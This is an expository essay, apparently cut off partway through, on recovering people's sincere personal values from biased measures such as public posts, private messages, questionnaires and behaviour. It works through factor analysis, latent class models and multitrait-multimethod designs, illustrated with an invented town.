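# Recovering a person's sincere values from several biased measures when no true value is available

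## What is a sincere value, and how does each measure distort it?

Personal values are broad goals, such as security, independence, the welfare of others or loyalty to inherited customs, that people treat as important across different parts of their lives. Social scientists use values to explain votes, careers and religious practice, and mostly learn about them by asking people. They can also read what people write, in public and sometimes in private, and watch what people do. These sources often give conflicting evidence. A man may praise his grandparents' way of life in a speech, complain about it to his wife, give it a middling rating in a survey and still observe all its feast days.

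A person's sincere value is what that person would hold important if no audience, reward or self-image distorted its expression. Nobody lives under those conditions, so researchers have no correct answer to check the measures against. Statisticians call such an unobserved quantity a latent variable, and they infer it from the pattern among observed measures, called indicators, each of which is fallible. The problem is whether four indicators (public text, private text, self-report and behaviour) can together reveal a value that none of them shows accurately.

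### Schwartz's values and an invented town

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz provides the standard example of what researchers try to measure. *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations* (Schwartz, 2003), which sets out his case for including values in the European Social Survey, defines values as desirable goals that hold across situations, vary in importance and guide people's lives. Some researchers dispute that values hold across situations, but if they don't, the four indicators have no single quantity in common. Schwartz distinguishes ten basic values: power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, self-direction, universalism, benevolence, tradition, conformity and security. They form a circle in which neighbouring values are compatible and opposite values conflict. Tradition, defined as respect for and acceptance of the customs and ideas of one's culture or religion,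 sits beside conformity and across from stimulation. Importance is relative in this theory, so what a person would give up for tradition matters more than whether he approves of it.

Schwartz devised the Portrait Values Questionnaire to measure the ten values. Respondents read or hear short descriptions of people and choose one of six answers, from "very much like me" to "not like me at all". The European Social Survey has used a version with 21 portraits since 2002. GESIS, a German social-science institute that documents the scale, lists two portraits for tradition. One describes a person who wants to be humble and modest and tries not to draw attention, and the other describes a person who follows the customs of his or her religion or family. Schwartz intended the portraits to capture values without telling respondents that values were the topic, but the second one largely reveals it by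 opening with "Tradition is important to him/her".

Suppose a town has 300 adults, including Anna, who runs the bakery. A researcher wants to know how much the town values tradition and how much Anna does, and scores four indicators from 1 (tradition does not matter) to 6 (it matters a great deal).

| Indicator | What the researcher scores | Anna's score |
|---|---|---|
| Public text | Posts on the town's online page | 5 |
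| Private text | Messages to her sister | 2 |
| Self-report | Answers to the two tradition portraits | 4 |
| Behaviour | Attendance at church and at the yearly procession | 5 |

Suppose Anna's sincere value is 3. Her four scores average 4, so averaging has not removed the distortion. Three of the four scores are too high, but we can't tell that from the table.

### Public text

Anna's customers read the town's page. People who write in public know that their readers can reward or punish them, with friendship and reputation as well as money.

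In *Silence and Noise*, Wang, Carpenetti and colleagues (2026) asked social media users how far this changes what they post. They surveyed 390 US adults recruited through the online research platform Prolific and interviewed 20 of them. Respondents rated their agreement with three statements about each tendency on a seven-point scale, which the researchers scored from −3 to +3 and averaged. On average, respondents agreed that their public and private opinions differ and that they feel drawn to conform. About 114 respondents (29.23 percent) reported amplifying their opinions.

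Because of that minority, a researcher can't treat the strength of a public opinion as a lower bound on the strength of the private one, as they could if audiences only made people milder. One of the men interviewed had no strong opinion on the Black Lives Matter movement but posted strong stances on it because his social circle expected them. His posts might look identical to those of a committed supporter.

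Only one of the three statements behind the 29 percent figure mentions amplifying. The other two concern expecting support for controversial opinions and having one's opinions reinforced by one's circle, and a person can agree with both without exaggerating anything. The survey also relies on self-report. Respondents gave their "true" and public opinions on the same questionnaire, and the researchers acknowledge that they recorded perceptions and intentions, not observed behaviour. Someone who likes to think of himself as candid will probably under-report the gap between his true and public opinions. The survey is therefore decent evidence that many people believe they adjust what they post, but weak evidence of how much they adjust it.

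Public text also leaves out the opinions people choose not to share. Wang and colleagues analysed 2,170 answers about whether respondents would share an opinion on a given topic, with six topics ranging from politics to religion. Respondents were more likely to stay silent if they saw little support among their connections, had large networks or seldom posted. In the town, the residents who care least for tradition may therefore never post about it, and the average of the posts would overstate the town's attachment even if every post were honest.

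### Private text

Private writing, such as diaries, letters and messages, can also misrepresent a person's sincere values. A message, for example, has a reader whose expectations can influence what the writer says. Anna's sister left the town years ago and finds its customs ridiculous. Anna is fond of her and plays along, so her private score of 2 understates her sincere value, just as an inflated self-report would overstate it. Researchers can compare the same people's public and private writing, but this shows only how their writing differs between two audiences, not how far each text is from the sincere value.

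A person writing a diary that nobody else will read still has a self-image to protect. Psychologists distinguish impression management, which is deliberate self-presentation to other people, from self-deceptive enhancement, which is a flattering view of oneself that one sincerely holds. Dåderman, Eriksson and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the balanced inventory of desirable responding*, measured both in 1,887 people in Sweden, including prison inmates, nurses and managers. A typical item for self-deception is "I am a completely rational person", while items for impression management include never having taken advantage of anyone. The two scores were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.015.

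If the two tendencies are that separate, removing the audience should weaken impression management but leave self-deception unchanged. A resident who sincerely but wrongly thinks of himself as a guardian of the old ways will say so in his diary. This is an inference, since the Swedish participants filled in questionnaires and nobody examined their private writing. Still, it is reason enough not to treat private text as a gold standard without separate evidence that privacy removes distortions other than impression management.

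### Self-report

Questionnaires have the advantage of asking everyone the same questions, but everyone can see, more or less, what a good answer would be. Schwartz himself raises the worry that self-reports might be lip service to values rather than true endorsement.

Rewards can distort how people describe themselves. *Testing the Level of Social Desirability During Job Interview on White-Collar Profession* compares 58 candidates for legal professions with a matched control group of 56 people. The candidates averaged 96 on impression management, against 71 for the control group, and 98 against 82 on self-deception. Students also scored higher on both scales when they answered as if in a job interview than when they answered honestly. If the self-deception items captured only sincerely held beliefs, an instruction to imagine an interview would have had little effect on them, so the line between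 deceiving others and deceiving oneself is probably less clear than the Swedish correlation suggests. Both scales measure self-presentation, so these results don't show how far a reward would shift answers about tradition.

People answering an ordinary survey aren't applying for a job, so the pressure is presumably milder, but it does not disappear. In *The relationship between self-report and indirect measures of values*, Danioni, Coen and colleagues (2020) gave 73 people both the portrait questionnaire and an indirect test of values. The two measures produced different value priorities, and social desirability was more strongly related to answers on the portrait questionnaire than to results on the indirect test. The result is suggestive at best with so few participants, and the disagreement doesn't show which measure is closer to the truth.

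Some people also rate most values as highly important, while others stay near the middle of the scale. Schwartz recommends correcting for this, for instance by subtracting each respondent's average over all 21 portraits from that respondent's scores. This helps when a person agrees with every portrait, but much less when a person overstates only how much they value tradition.

### Behaviour

Actions depend on habit, opportunity and the sacrifice they require, as well as on a person's values. People often trust actions over words because actions require some sacrifice, but they can still be misleading. Anna goes to church because her mother can no longer drive, and she joins the procession because the bakery closes that day and she has walked in it since she was six. A neighbour who cares far more about tradition works on Sundays and so misses church.

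Even a free choice seldom expresses one value. Church attendance, in Schwartz's own example, may promote tradition, conformity, security and benevolence at once, at the expense of hedonism, self-direction and stimulation. The links between single acts and single values can be faint. In the 2012 round of the European Social Survey, which covered 54,673 people in 29 countries, GESIS found a correlation of 0.06 between benevolence and how often people worked for voluntary or charitable organisations, and of zero for tradition. (The respondents reported the volunteering themselves, so this is behaviour seen through self-report.)

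Schwartz responds to the worry about lip service by pointing to behaviour. Self-reported values correlate, as his theory predicts, with voting, consumer purchases, religious observance, choice of university subject and other behaviour. This is good evidence that the answers contain information about values, but it doesn't show how biased the answers are, because behaviour also depends on things other than values.

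### The measurement equation

Researchers can write all four indicators in the same form:

**x = intercept + loading × value + bias + error**

Here x is one person's score on one indicator, and the value is that person's sincere value. The loading is how much the score changes for each one-point change in the value. With a loading of 0.6, two residents whose sincere values differ by one point will differ by 0.6 points in their posts, other things being equal. The intercept is the score that goes with a value of zero. Suppose Anna's public posts have an intercept of 2 and a loading of 0.6. Her sincere value of 3 contributes 1.8, which brings the score to 3.8. Her wish to please customers adds a bias of 1 and chance adds 0.2, giving the 5 in the table.

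Chance here means random error, such as a sentimental mood on the day of the post or a hurried tick in the wrong box. It raises some scores and lowers others, so over 300 residents it nearly cancels out and barely affects the town's average. It can still badly mislead a researcher about Anna.

A constant bias has the opposite effect. If every resident overstates tradition by half a point, the order of the residents and the distances between them stay correct, but the town's average is half a point too high, and adding more residents won't correct it. The half point becomes part of the intercept. An intercept of 2 could be a sincere 2, or a sincere 1.5 plus half a point of bias, and we can't tell which from the posts alone.

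Anna's extra point is a bias that varies between people, since a retired neighbour with no customers has no reason to add it. Such a bias distorts comparisons between residents, and it cancels out of the average only if the overstatements balance the understatements. Differences in how people use the answer scale are also this kind of bias.

The hardest case is a bias that correlates with the value itself. Suppose the residents who care least for tradition exaggerate the most because they have the most to hide, and the exaggeration shrinks by 0.3 for each additional point of sincere value. If the true loading is 0.9, the posts will move by only 0.6 per point. The bias then looks like a lower loading, and the town looks more uniform than it is.

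People may overrate tradition to look good. *Value priorities and social desirability* (Schwartz and colleagues, 1997) studied 207 Israeli adults and 131 Finnish social-work students, and found that those who gave socially desirable answers also tended to rate tradition, conformity, security and benevolence highly. They may have inflated these ratings, or people who care about social harmony may really want approval. The researchers tested for two signs of inflation. They found weak evidence that socially desirable responding raises the importance of values in general, and no evidence that it pulls people's ratings towards those of their surroundings, so they favoured the second explanation. *Value priorities, impression management and self-deceptive enhancement* (Danioni and Barni, 2021) confirmed the pattern for impression management among 224 Italians but found a different one for self-deception.

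The substantive reading seems plausible, but all these studies compare one questionnaire with another, and Dåderman and colleagues describe a continuing dispute over whether such scales measure distortion, personality or both. It may not be possible to fully separate distortion from personality here. *A Conceptual Framework for Understanding Variability in Student Perceptions* suggests that social desirability may be inevitable in this field, because values are by nature things people consider desirable.

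In terms of the equation, reliability is the share of the differences between people's scores that does not come from random error, and validity is the extent to which those differences reflect the sincere value. For the two tradition portraits, GESIS puts reliability at 0.40 across all countries and at 0.15 in Denmark, on a scale where 1 is perfect. GESIS estimates reliability from the correlation between the portraits, and a reliability of 0.40 implies a correlation of only about 0.25. It attributes such low figures to the small number of portraits and the deliberate choice to vary their content. For example, a modest person may have no interest in customs. Higher reliability would not guarantee validity, because a resident who overstates tradition by the same amount every time still gives consistent answers.

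Most methods for combining indicators also assume local independence, which means that the indicators are unrelated once the sincere value is fixed. Among residents whose sincere value is 3, a high score in public posts should not predict a high score in private messages or on the portraits. Random error satisfies this assumption, but self-deception violates it because a resident's flattering view of himself affects his posts, diary and questionnaire alike. In the data, this shared bias looks the same as agreement about the value.

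## What do agreements among biased measures reveal, and what do they leave open?

If two indicators rise and fall together across the town, they have a common cause, which the researcher hopes is the sincere value. Factor analysis is the standard way to model this. It treats observed scores as linear functions of a few latent variables, called factors, plus noise. The simplest version has one factor, which represents the sincere value.

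### One factor, two indicators, then three

Suppose the researcher rescales the value and every indicator so that each has an average of 0 and a variance of 1 across the residents. The intercepts then drop out, and the measurement equation for indicator j becomes

**xⱼ = λⱼ × V + eⱼ**

Here V is the sincere value, λⱼ is the loading and eⱼ is the error, which covers everything else. *Single Latent Variable Model* (Kenny, 2011) lists the standard assumptions that V is unrelated to the errors and that the errors are unrelated to each other (local independence). On this scale, a loading is the correlation between the indicator and the factor.

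To get the correlation between two indicators, multiply their equations and average over the residents. Every term that contains an error averages to zero and V² averages to 1, which leaves

**r₁₂ = λ₁ × λ₂**

Suppose public posts and the portrait questionnaire correlate at 0.42. Loadings of 0.7 for the posts and 0.6 for the questionnaire would produce that correlation, but so would 0.6 and 0.7, 0.84 and 0.5, or posts that measure the value perfectly and a questionnaire with a loading of 0.42. The researcher can't tell which measure is better, because the correlation gives only one equation for two unknown loadings.

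A third indicator, private messages, adds two equations and only one unknown: r₁₃ = λ₁λ₃ and r₂₃ = λ₂λ₃. Multiplying r₁₂ by r₁₃ gives λ₁²λ₂λ₃, and dividing by r₂₃ removes λ₂λ₃:

**λ₁² = r₁₂ × r₁₃ / r₂₃**

Suppose r₁₃ is 0.35 and r₂₃ is 0.30. Then λ₁² = 0.42 × 0.35 / 0.30 = 0.49, so posts have a loading of 0.7. Swapping the indicators in the formula gives loadings of 0.6 for the questionnaire and 0.5 for the messages. The researcher can therefore calculate how closely each measure follows the factor without observing the factor itself.

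The signs of the loadings are a convention, since reversing all three (and so measuring indifference to tradition) leaves the correlations unchanged. Kenny also requires the product of the three correlations to be positive, because otherwise the formula gives a negative squared loading. A squared loading above 1 is also impossible. Except when the correlations give one of these impossible results, three indicators cannot test the model, because three loadings can reproduce any other three correlations exactly.

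That matters as soon as two indicators share a bias. Suppose some residents like to appear traditional, and this affects their posts and their questionnaire answers but not their private messages. Let the shared bias replace part of the random error and add 0.12 to r₁₂, which becomes 0.54. The formula now gives these loadings:

| Indicator | True loading | Loading from the formula |
|---|---|---|
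| Public posts | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Questionnaire | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Private messages | 0.50 | 0.44 |

The loadings overstate the accuracy of the two distorted measures and understate that of the clean one. A researcher who weights the measures by these loadings will rely even more on the distorted ones. This error can't be detected from the three correlations, because the wrong loadings fit them perfectly.

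### The tetrad test

A fourth indicator makes some shared biases visible. Let behaviour have a loading of 0.4, so that it correlates at 0.28 with posts, 0.24 with the questionnaire and 0.20 with messages. Four indicators can be split into two pairs in three ways. If one factor explains everything, multiplying the correlations of the two pairs always gives the product of all four loadings:

**r₁₂ × r₃₄ = r₁₃ × r₂₄ = r₁₄ × r₂₃**

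Without the shared bias, each product is 0.084. The differences between the products are called tetrads, and under the one-factor model they are all zero. With the shared bias, r₁₂ × r₃₄ rises to 0.54 × 0.20 = 0.108 while the other two products stay at 0.084. The tetrads are then not all zero, so the model fails the test.

The failure doesn't show which measures share a bias. Posts and questionnaire may share an extra 0.12, as they do here. Alternatively, the inflated loadings may be correct, in which case behaviour has a loading of 0.35, and messages and behaviour share an extra 0.044. Both accounts fit all six correlations equally well. A third account has two latent variables with two indicators each. *Learning Measurement Models for Unobserved Variables* (2012) lists this as a structure that makes exactly one tetrad vanish.

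Sampling error is another obstacle. *Algebraic Factor Analysis* gives a formula for the variance of a sample tetrad, which a researcher can use to build a test. If the scores are normally distributed, the standard error with 300 residents is about 0.03, which is larger than the gap of 0.024 in this example. The gap would be twice its standard error with around 2,000 residents, so a town of 300 could easily pass the test despite a bias large enough to matter.

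Passing the tetrad test can also mislead, however large the sample. According to *Learning Measurement Models for Unobserved Variables*, all three tetrads vanish if one latent variable drives three indicators and a different one drives the fourth, however the two latent variables are related. Suppose posts, questionnaire and messages all reflect a resident's self-image, with loadings of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, while behaviour reflects the sincere value with a loading of 0.8. If self-image and value correlate at 0.5, behaviour correlates with posts at 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.28, as before, and the other correlations are also unchanged. The one-factor model gives behaviour the lowest loading, 0.4, although behaviour is the best measure of the value, correlating with it at 0.8. Posts, which the model ranks first, correlate with the value at only 0.35.

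### Why a fully shared bias is invisible

The problem is worse when the bias reaches every indicator. Add a shared bias B, with a variance of 1 and unrelated to the value:

**xⱼ = λⱼ × V + βⱼ × B + eⱼ**

The correlation between indicators j and k is now λⱼλₖ + βⱼβₖ. Suppose the bias enters every indicator in proportion to its loading, so that an indicator that responds twice as strongly to the value also responds twice as strongly to the bias. The researcher fits one factor and finds loadings that we can call μⱼ. Pick any number s between 0 and 1, and set

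**λⱼ = √s × μⱼ and βⱼ = √(1 − s) × μⱼ**

Then λⱼλₖ + βⱼβₖ = s × μⱼμₖ + (1 − s) × μⱼμₖ = μⱼμₖ. This result does not depend on s, the share of the factor's variance that comes from the sincere value. The error variances do not depend on s either, because λⱼ² + βⱼ² = μⱼ². If V and B are normally distributed, the whole distribution of the data is the same for every s.

| Share of value in the factor | Posts: value and bias loadings | Questionnaire: value and bias loadings | Correlation |
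|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.700 and 0 | 0.600 and 0 | 0.42 |
| Half | 0.495 and 0.495 | 0.424 and 0.424 | 0.42 |
| None | 0 and 0.700 | 0 and 0.600 | 0.42 |

Adding indicators doesn't help if the bias enters them in the same way. A hundred such indicators would satisfy every tetrad constraint, and s could still be anywhere from 0 to 1. Adding residents doesn't help either, because it only makes the estimates of μⱼ more precise.

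Exact proportionality can arise without coincidence. Suppose residents sincerely misjudge how much they care about tradition, and everything they write, answer or do follows from that judgement. Each indicator then depends on V + B as a single quantity, so its bias is proportional to its loading.

When the bias isn't proportional, fitting a second factor can separate it only if the researcher sets some loadings from outside knowledge, for example by claiming that the wish to look traditional has no effect on behaviour. *Matching Criterion for Identifiability in Sparse Factor Analysis* (2025) explains that without such restrictions, the factors can be rotated. This means replacing V and B with two new mixtures of them, which changes the loadings but not the covariances. Four indicators are also too few, as they give only six correlations for eight loadings.

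### Averages leave even more open

Correlations ignore averages, but adding the averages does not supply the missing information. On the original scale, four indicators give only four averages, while there are five unknowns, namely the town's average value and four combinations of intercept and bias.

Following the town over time doesn't solve this. Suppose that over ten years the average rises by 0.30 for posts, which have a loading of 0.6 points per point of value, and by 0.25 for the questionnaire, which has a loading of 0.5. The residents may have come to value tradition half a point more. They may instead value it exactly as before but have a self-image that is half a point more traditional, or the value may have risen by 0.2 and the self-image by 0.3. In general the change in indicator j's average is

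**λⱼ × (change in value + change in shared bias)**

and only the sum in brackets affects the data. A bias that shifts the indicators unevenly is no easier to remove, because each indicator brings its own unknown shift. To learn how far the value moved, the researcher must assume that the bias in at least one indicator stayed the same.

### Values that people either hold or don't

A latent class model suits questions about values that have a yes or no answer, such as whether a resident believes children should be raised in the local religion. The model has one unknown for the prevalence, which is the share of residents who hold the view. Each indicator adds two more unknowns, its false positive rate (a "yes" from someone who doesn't hold the view) and its false negative rate (a "no" from someone who does).

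With J indicators there are 2J + 1 unknowns, and the proportions of residents with each pattern of answers give 2ᴶ − 1 independent numbers. Two indicators therefore give three numbers for five unknowns. Suppose 102 of the 300 residents say yes in both posts and messages, 102 say no in both, 48 say yes only in posts, and 48 say yes only in messages. These counts fit equally well if half the town holds the view and both indicators err 20 percent of the time in each direction, or if half holds it, posts never err and messages err 32 percent of the time.

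Three indicators give seven numbers for seven unknowns. If local independence holds and every indicator is informative, these numbers determine everything except which class is the "yes" class. The pairwise associations are used like the correlations in the three-indicator formula, and the way all three answers vary together determines the prevalence. Estimates of such three-way patterns are unstable when data are scarce, and *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) raises this problem with methods that rely on them.

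Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, provided a practical method for estimating observers' error rates from patient records, where several observers may record different answers and nobody knows the patient's true response. Their method allows any number of categories and gives each observer separate error rates. *Inferring ground truth from multi-annotator ordinal data* (2013) presents these rates as a table for each observer, with the probability of each recorded answer given each true one.

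The algorithm alternates between two steps. It starts with guesses for the prevalence and the error rates and uses them to calculate the probability that each person belongs to each class. Suppose the initial guess is that half the town holds the view, and that a holder says yes in posts, messages and the questionnaire with probabilities 0.8, 0.6 and 0.7, and a non-holder with probabilities 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4. Anna says yes, no and yes. A holder would give these answers with probability 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.224 and a non-holder with probability 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.108, so Anna is a holder with probability 0.67. The algorithm then re-estimates the prevalence and the error rates, counting Anna as 0.67 of a holder and 0.33 of a non-holder. It repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

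The procedure that Dawid and Skene called slow but sure reliably finds estimates that fit the data well, but those estimates may not be true. *Crowdsourcing via Annotator Co-occurrence Imputation and Provable Symmetric Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2021) notes that nobody understood at the time whether the model was identified. Later researchers supplied conditions under which it is, but those conditions still rest on local independence. If residents answer according to how traditional they like to appear, the algorithm will sort them by that preference.

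### Two groups in place of a third indicator

Researchers who have only two indicators can sometimes estimate their error rates by adding a second group of people. *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) considers two medical tests given to everyone in two populations. Each population gives three independent numbers, for a total of six. If the tests have the same error rates in both populations, there are also six unknowns: four error rates and two prevalences. The prevalences must differ, because otherwise the second population only repeats the first.

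The equations have two solutions, which differ only in which group is labeled sick and which is labeled healthy. Hui and Walter choose between them by assuming that the standard test is better than chance.

Hui and Walter tried the method on two skin tests for tuberculosis, the established Mantoux test and the new Tine test, using results from 555 people in a school district in the southern United States and 1,322 in a sanatorium study in Missouri. They estimated prevalences of 2.7 and 71.7 percent in the two groups, and false negative rates of 3.4 percent for the Mantoux test and 3.1 percent for the Tine test. An earlier study of 362 patients with tuberculosis confirmed by laboratory culture had found false negative rates of 3.0 and 3.3 percent, respectively. The agreement is impressive, particularly because both were skin tests, and Hui and Walter think independent errors are most reasonable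 to assume for tests with unrelated bases, such as an X-ray and a blood test. But the comparison covers only false negatives, and the method uses all six numbers in the data to estimate six unknowns, so the data can't also test its assumptions.

For values, equal error rates across populations are much harder to believe. Suppose exactly half the people in a village and half in a suburb hold a traditional view. In the suburb, posts and questionnaire answers are each wrong for 10 percent of holders and 10 percent of non-holders. In the village, where people admire tradition, every holder expresses the view on both measures, and 20 percent of non-holders claim it on each. Hui and Walter's equations then give prevalences of 56 percent in the village and 44 percent in the suburb, with plausible error rates of 15 percent for false positives and 5 percent for false negatives. These estimates fit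 the data perfectly, and the researcher would report a difference in values where there is only a difference in candour. This is probably the usual situation, because places where more people hold a value are often places where professing it is rewarded.

### When the latent class isn't the true class

Spencer (2008), in *When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers?*, distinguishes the class a model constructs from the true class the researcher cares about. He builds on a 1988 result by John Uebersax. If each indicator does at least as well as chance at identifying the constructed class, and the true class has no further influence on the answers once the constructed class is fixed, then the indicators' true error rates are at least as high as the error rates the model estimates.

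Suppose the constructed class is "presents as traditional", and both error rates relative to it are 10 percent. Suppose also that 20 percent of the residents who don't hold the value still present as traditional. That 20 percent say yes 90 percent of the time, and the other 80 percent say yes 10 percent of the time. The false positive rate relative to the value itself is therefore 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 26 percent, compared with 10 percent relative to the class.

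Spencer gives an example in which the truth was available. Margaret Pepe and Holly Janes analysed three hearing tests taken by 666 people and compared the estimates from a latent class model with the results of a trusted reference test. The model estimated false positive rates of 13, 13 and 31 percent, while the rates based on the reference test were 40, 36 and 54 percent. The model also underestimated the false negative rates. A comparison of alumni survey answers with university transcripts mostly shows the same pattern.

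The rule has exceptions. In an example Spencer constructed, error rates also depend on a background characteristic that is itself related to the true class, and the model greatly exaggerates the errors. He also applied his bounds to 271 criminal trials. A latent class model had estimated the judges' rate of wrongly favouring conviction at 37 percent, and he could not determine whether that figure was too high or too low. In the town, the second assumption would fail if self-image governed what residents write while the sincere value directly influenced what they do.

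Spencer divides the total error in an estimated error rate into sampling error, errors from a badly specified model or sample, and invalidity, which is the gap between the constructed class and the true one. A larger sample reduces only the sampling error. Local independence among the answers also gives little reassurance. Citing work by Patrick Suppes and Mario Zanotti, Spencer notes that some latent variable can always produce it if the variable may take more than two values.

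### Behaviour doesn't separate wants from the way people act on them

All these models assume a simple relationship between the value and the indicator, either a straight line plus noise or a pair of error rates. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what behaviour reveals without such an assumption. Their argument is about people, although they were concerned with machines that infer what people want by watching them.

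A person can be described by a reward function, which measures how much the person values each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's rationality, habits and biases. Even if an observer knows the environment and exactly what the person would do in every situation, for any reward function there is a planner that would produce that behaviour. One such planner produces the same behaviour whatever the reward function is.

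Nobody would seriously propose such a planner for Anna, but Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function together. Among the shortest descriptions are a person who wants nothing and simply behaves this way, one who wants exactly whatever she does and acts on it perfectly, and one who wants the reverse and always chooses the worst option. For any sensible account of Anna as someone who values tradition and acts on it imperfectly, another account of about equal length reverses both her wants and her way of acting on them.

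The proof depends on a programming language in which operations such as reversing a sign are short. The claim that the sensible account is longer than the absurd ones is a conjecture supported by informal arguments. I don't think either point shows that simplicity can identify the sensible account, since a preference for short descriptions would still have to separate it from its mirror image.

Their solution is to add what they call normative assumptions, beliefs about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational. These can't come from observation alone. People routinely judge each other's wants and often agree, so they must already share some of these assumptions. Assuming that the measurement equation is linear is also a normative assumption, as is treating church attendance as evidence that someone values tradition rather than evidence against it.

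### Ratings don't show which rater is neutral

A recent result concerns judgements in place of actions. X, the social media platform, attaches fact-checking notes to posts through a system called Community Notes, in which volunteers rate proposed notes and an algorithm tries to separate a note's quality from the raters' politics. Gamba, Ha and colleagues (2026), in *Can Ideologues Agree on Quality?*, prove that ratings alone can't achieve this. Leaving aside constants and noise, they write a rating as

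**rating = quality of the note + rater's ideology × note's leaning**

Subtracting any number γ from every rater's ideology and adding γ times each note's leaning to its quality leaves every rating unchanged, because the two changes cancel. In one example, note A has a quality of 0.8 and leans left (−1), while note B has a quality of 0.6 and leans right (+1). The three raters have ideologies of −0.5, 0 and 2. With γ = 1, the qualities become −0.2 and 1.6, so B is now better than A, but all six ratings stay the same. The shift changes which ideology counts as neutral. For any two notes with different leanings, some shift reverses which has the higher quality.

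The algorithm still produces one answer because it penalises large parameter values. Gamba and colleagues show that, if quality and leaning are uncorrelated, this penalty pulls the neutral point towards the average rater. The algorithm therefore recovers the right order for every set of notes only if the average rater is neutral. These results assume that the rating equation is correct. In simulations with two other forms of the equation, the algorithm failed to recover quality even from a balanced pool of raters.

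The same algebra applies to the town, with residents in place of notes and indicators in place of raters. If every indicator responds equally to the sincere value, a resident's score is that value plus the indicator's sensitivity to image times the resident's concern for image. Anna scores 5 in posts and 2 in messages, and a retired neighbour scores 3.5 in both. Anna values tradition less than he does if messages are the neutral indicator, but more if posts are.

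Gamba and colleagues suggest three remedies. Experts can label some notes, but this sets the neutral point at the experts' own perspective. A platform can also require high ratings from both sides, which favours notes with little leaning, whose estimated quality hardly depends on the neutral point. In the town, this would mean drawing conclusions only about residents like the neighbour, whose scores barely change with the audience. It would fail if a self-image raised all of his scores together. Finally, a platform can use features that bear directly on quality, such as whether a note cites its sources. The equivalent for a sincere value would have to be an anchor, an indicator whose relation to the value the researcher knows from some other source.

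## How does a multitrait-multimethod design separate values from methods?

Anchors are hard to find, but researchers can learn more from the same four indicators by using each one to measure several values. Suppose a resident scores high on tradition, benevolence and stimulation in the questionnaire but not in her messages. The most likely reason is how she answers questionnaires, perhaps by ticking high numbers for everything. All three values are unlikely to matter more to her just when she fills in a questionnaire, especially since tradition and stimulation are opposed.

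Campbell and Fiske (1959) built a research design on this idea in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*. They treat every score as a combination of the trait the researcher wants to measure and the method used to measure it. Variation that comes from the method is called a method effect. In the town, the traits are values and the methods are the four indicators. The design needs at least two traits and two methods, because otherwise a high correlation could come from either similar traits or a shared method.

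Campbell and Fiske also distinguish reliability from validity by how similar the methods are. Agreement between two very similar ways of measuring a trait shows reliability, while agreement between two very different ways is evidence of validity. Agreement between two tradition portraits in one questionnaire can therefore show only that the questionnaire is reliable, but agreement between posts and church attendance is some evidence of validity.

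### Three values, four indicators and one matrix

Suppose the researcher scores all 300 residents on tradition, benevolence and stimulation using each of the four indicators. That gives 12 scores per resident and 66 correlations between the scores.

We can see what the design detects by making up an example in which the truth is known. Suppose the loadings for all three values are the same as before, at 0.7 for posts, 0.6 for the questionnaire, 0.5 for messages and 0.4 for behaviour. Sincere tradition correlates at 0.3 with benevolence and −0.4 with stimulation, and benevolence correlates at −0.2 with stimulation. Each indicator also has its own method effect, which raises a resident's scores on all three values together. Some residents post emphatically about everything, some tick high numbers on the questionnaire, some gush in messages, and some have the free time to attend church, help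 neighbours and go on trips. The method loadings are 0.4 for posts, 0.5 for the questionnaire, 0.3 for messages and 0.5 for behaviour, and the method effects are unrelated to each other.

This is the part of the matrix for posts (P) and the questionnaire (Q):

| | P tradition | P benevolence | P stimulation | Q tradition | Q benevolence | Q stimulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P tradition | (0.65) | | | | | |
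| P benevolence | 0.31 | (0.65) | | | | |
| P stimulation | −0.04 | 0.06 | (0.65) | | | |
| Q tradition | 0.42 | 0.13 | −0.17 | (0.61) | | |
| Q benevolence | 0.13 | 0.42 | −0.08 | 0.36 | (0.61) | |
| Q stimulation | −0.17 | −0.08 | 0.42 | 0.11 | 0.18 | (0.61) |

The numbers in brackets are reliabilities. Campbell and Fiske call the three correlations of 0.42 the validity diagonal, since each compares the same trait across two methods. The heterotrait-heteromethod triangles on either side of the diagonal contain the correlations between different traits measured by different methods. The correlations between different traits measured by the same method, such as 0.36 for tradition and benevolence in the questionnaire, form the heterotrait-monomethod triangles.

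Because the invented town is so regular, a shorter table can hold the whole matrix:

| Indicators compared | Same value | Tradition, benevolence | Tradition, stimulation | Benevolence, stimulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posts only | (0.65) | 0.31 | −0.04 | 0.06 |
| Questionnaire only | (0.61) | 0.36 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| Messages only | (0.34) | 0.17 | −0.01 | 0.04 |
| Behaviour only | (0.41) | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
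| Posts, questionnaire | 0.42 | 0.13 | −0.17 | −0.08 |
| Posts, messages | 0.35 | 0.11 | −0.14 | −0.07 |
| Posts, behaviour | 0.28 | 0.08 | −0.11 | −0.06 |
| Questionnaire, messages | 0.30 | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.06 |
| Questionnaire, behaviour | 0.24 | 0.07 | −0.10 | −0.05 |
| Messages, behaviour | 0.20 | 0.06 | −0.08 | −0.04 |

### The four criteria

Campbell and Fiske first ask for convergent validity, meaning that correlations between different measures of the same trait should differ significantly from zero and be large enough to be worth pursuing. In the town, these correlations range from 0.20 to 0.42. With 300 residents, even 0.20 is more than three standard errors above zero.

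Their other three criteria concern discriminant validity, or whether measures of different traits can be told apart. One is that a measure of tradition should correlate more with another indicator's measure of tradition than with that indicator's measure of a different value. Campbell and Fiske found that published measures often failed even this basic requirement. The town's data meet it easily, since messages and behaviour correlate at 0.20 on the same value and at no more than 0.06 on different values.

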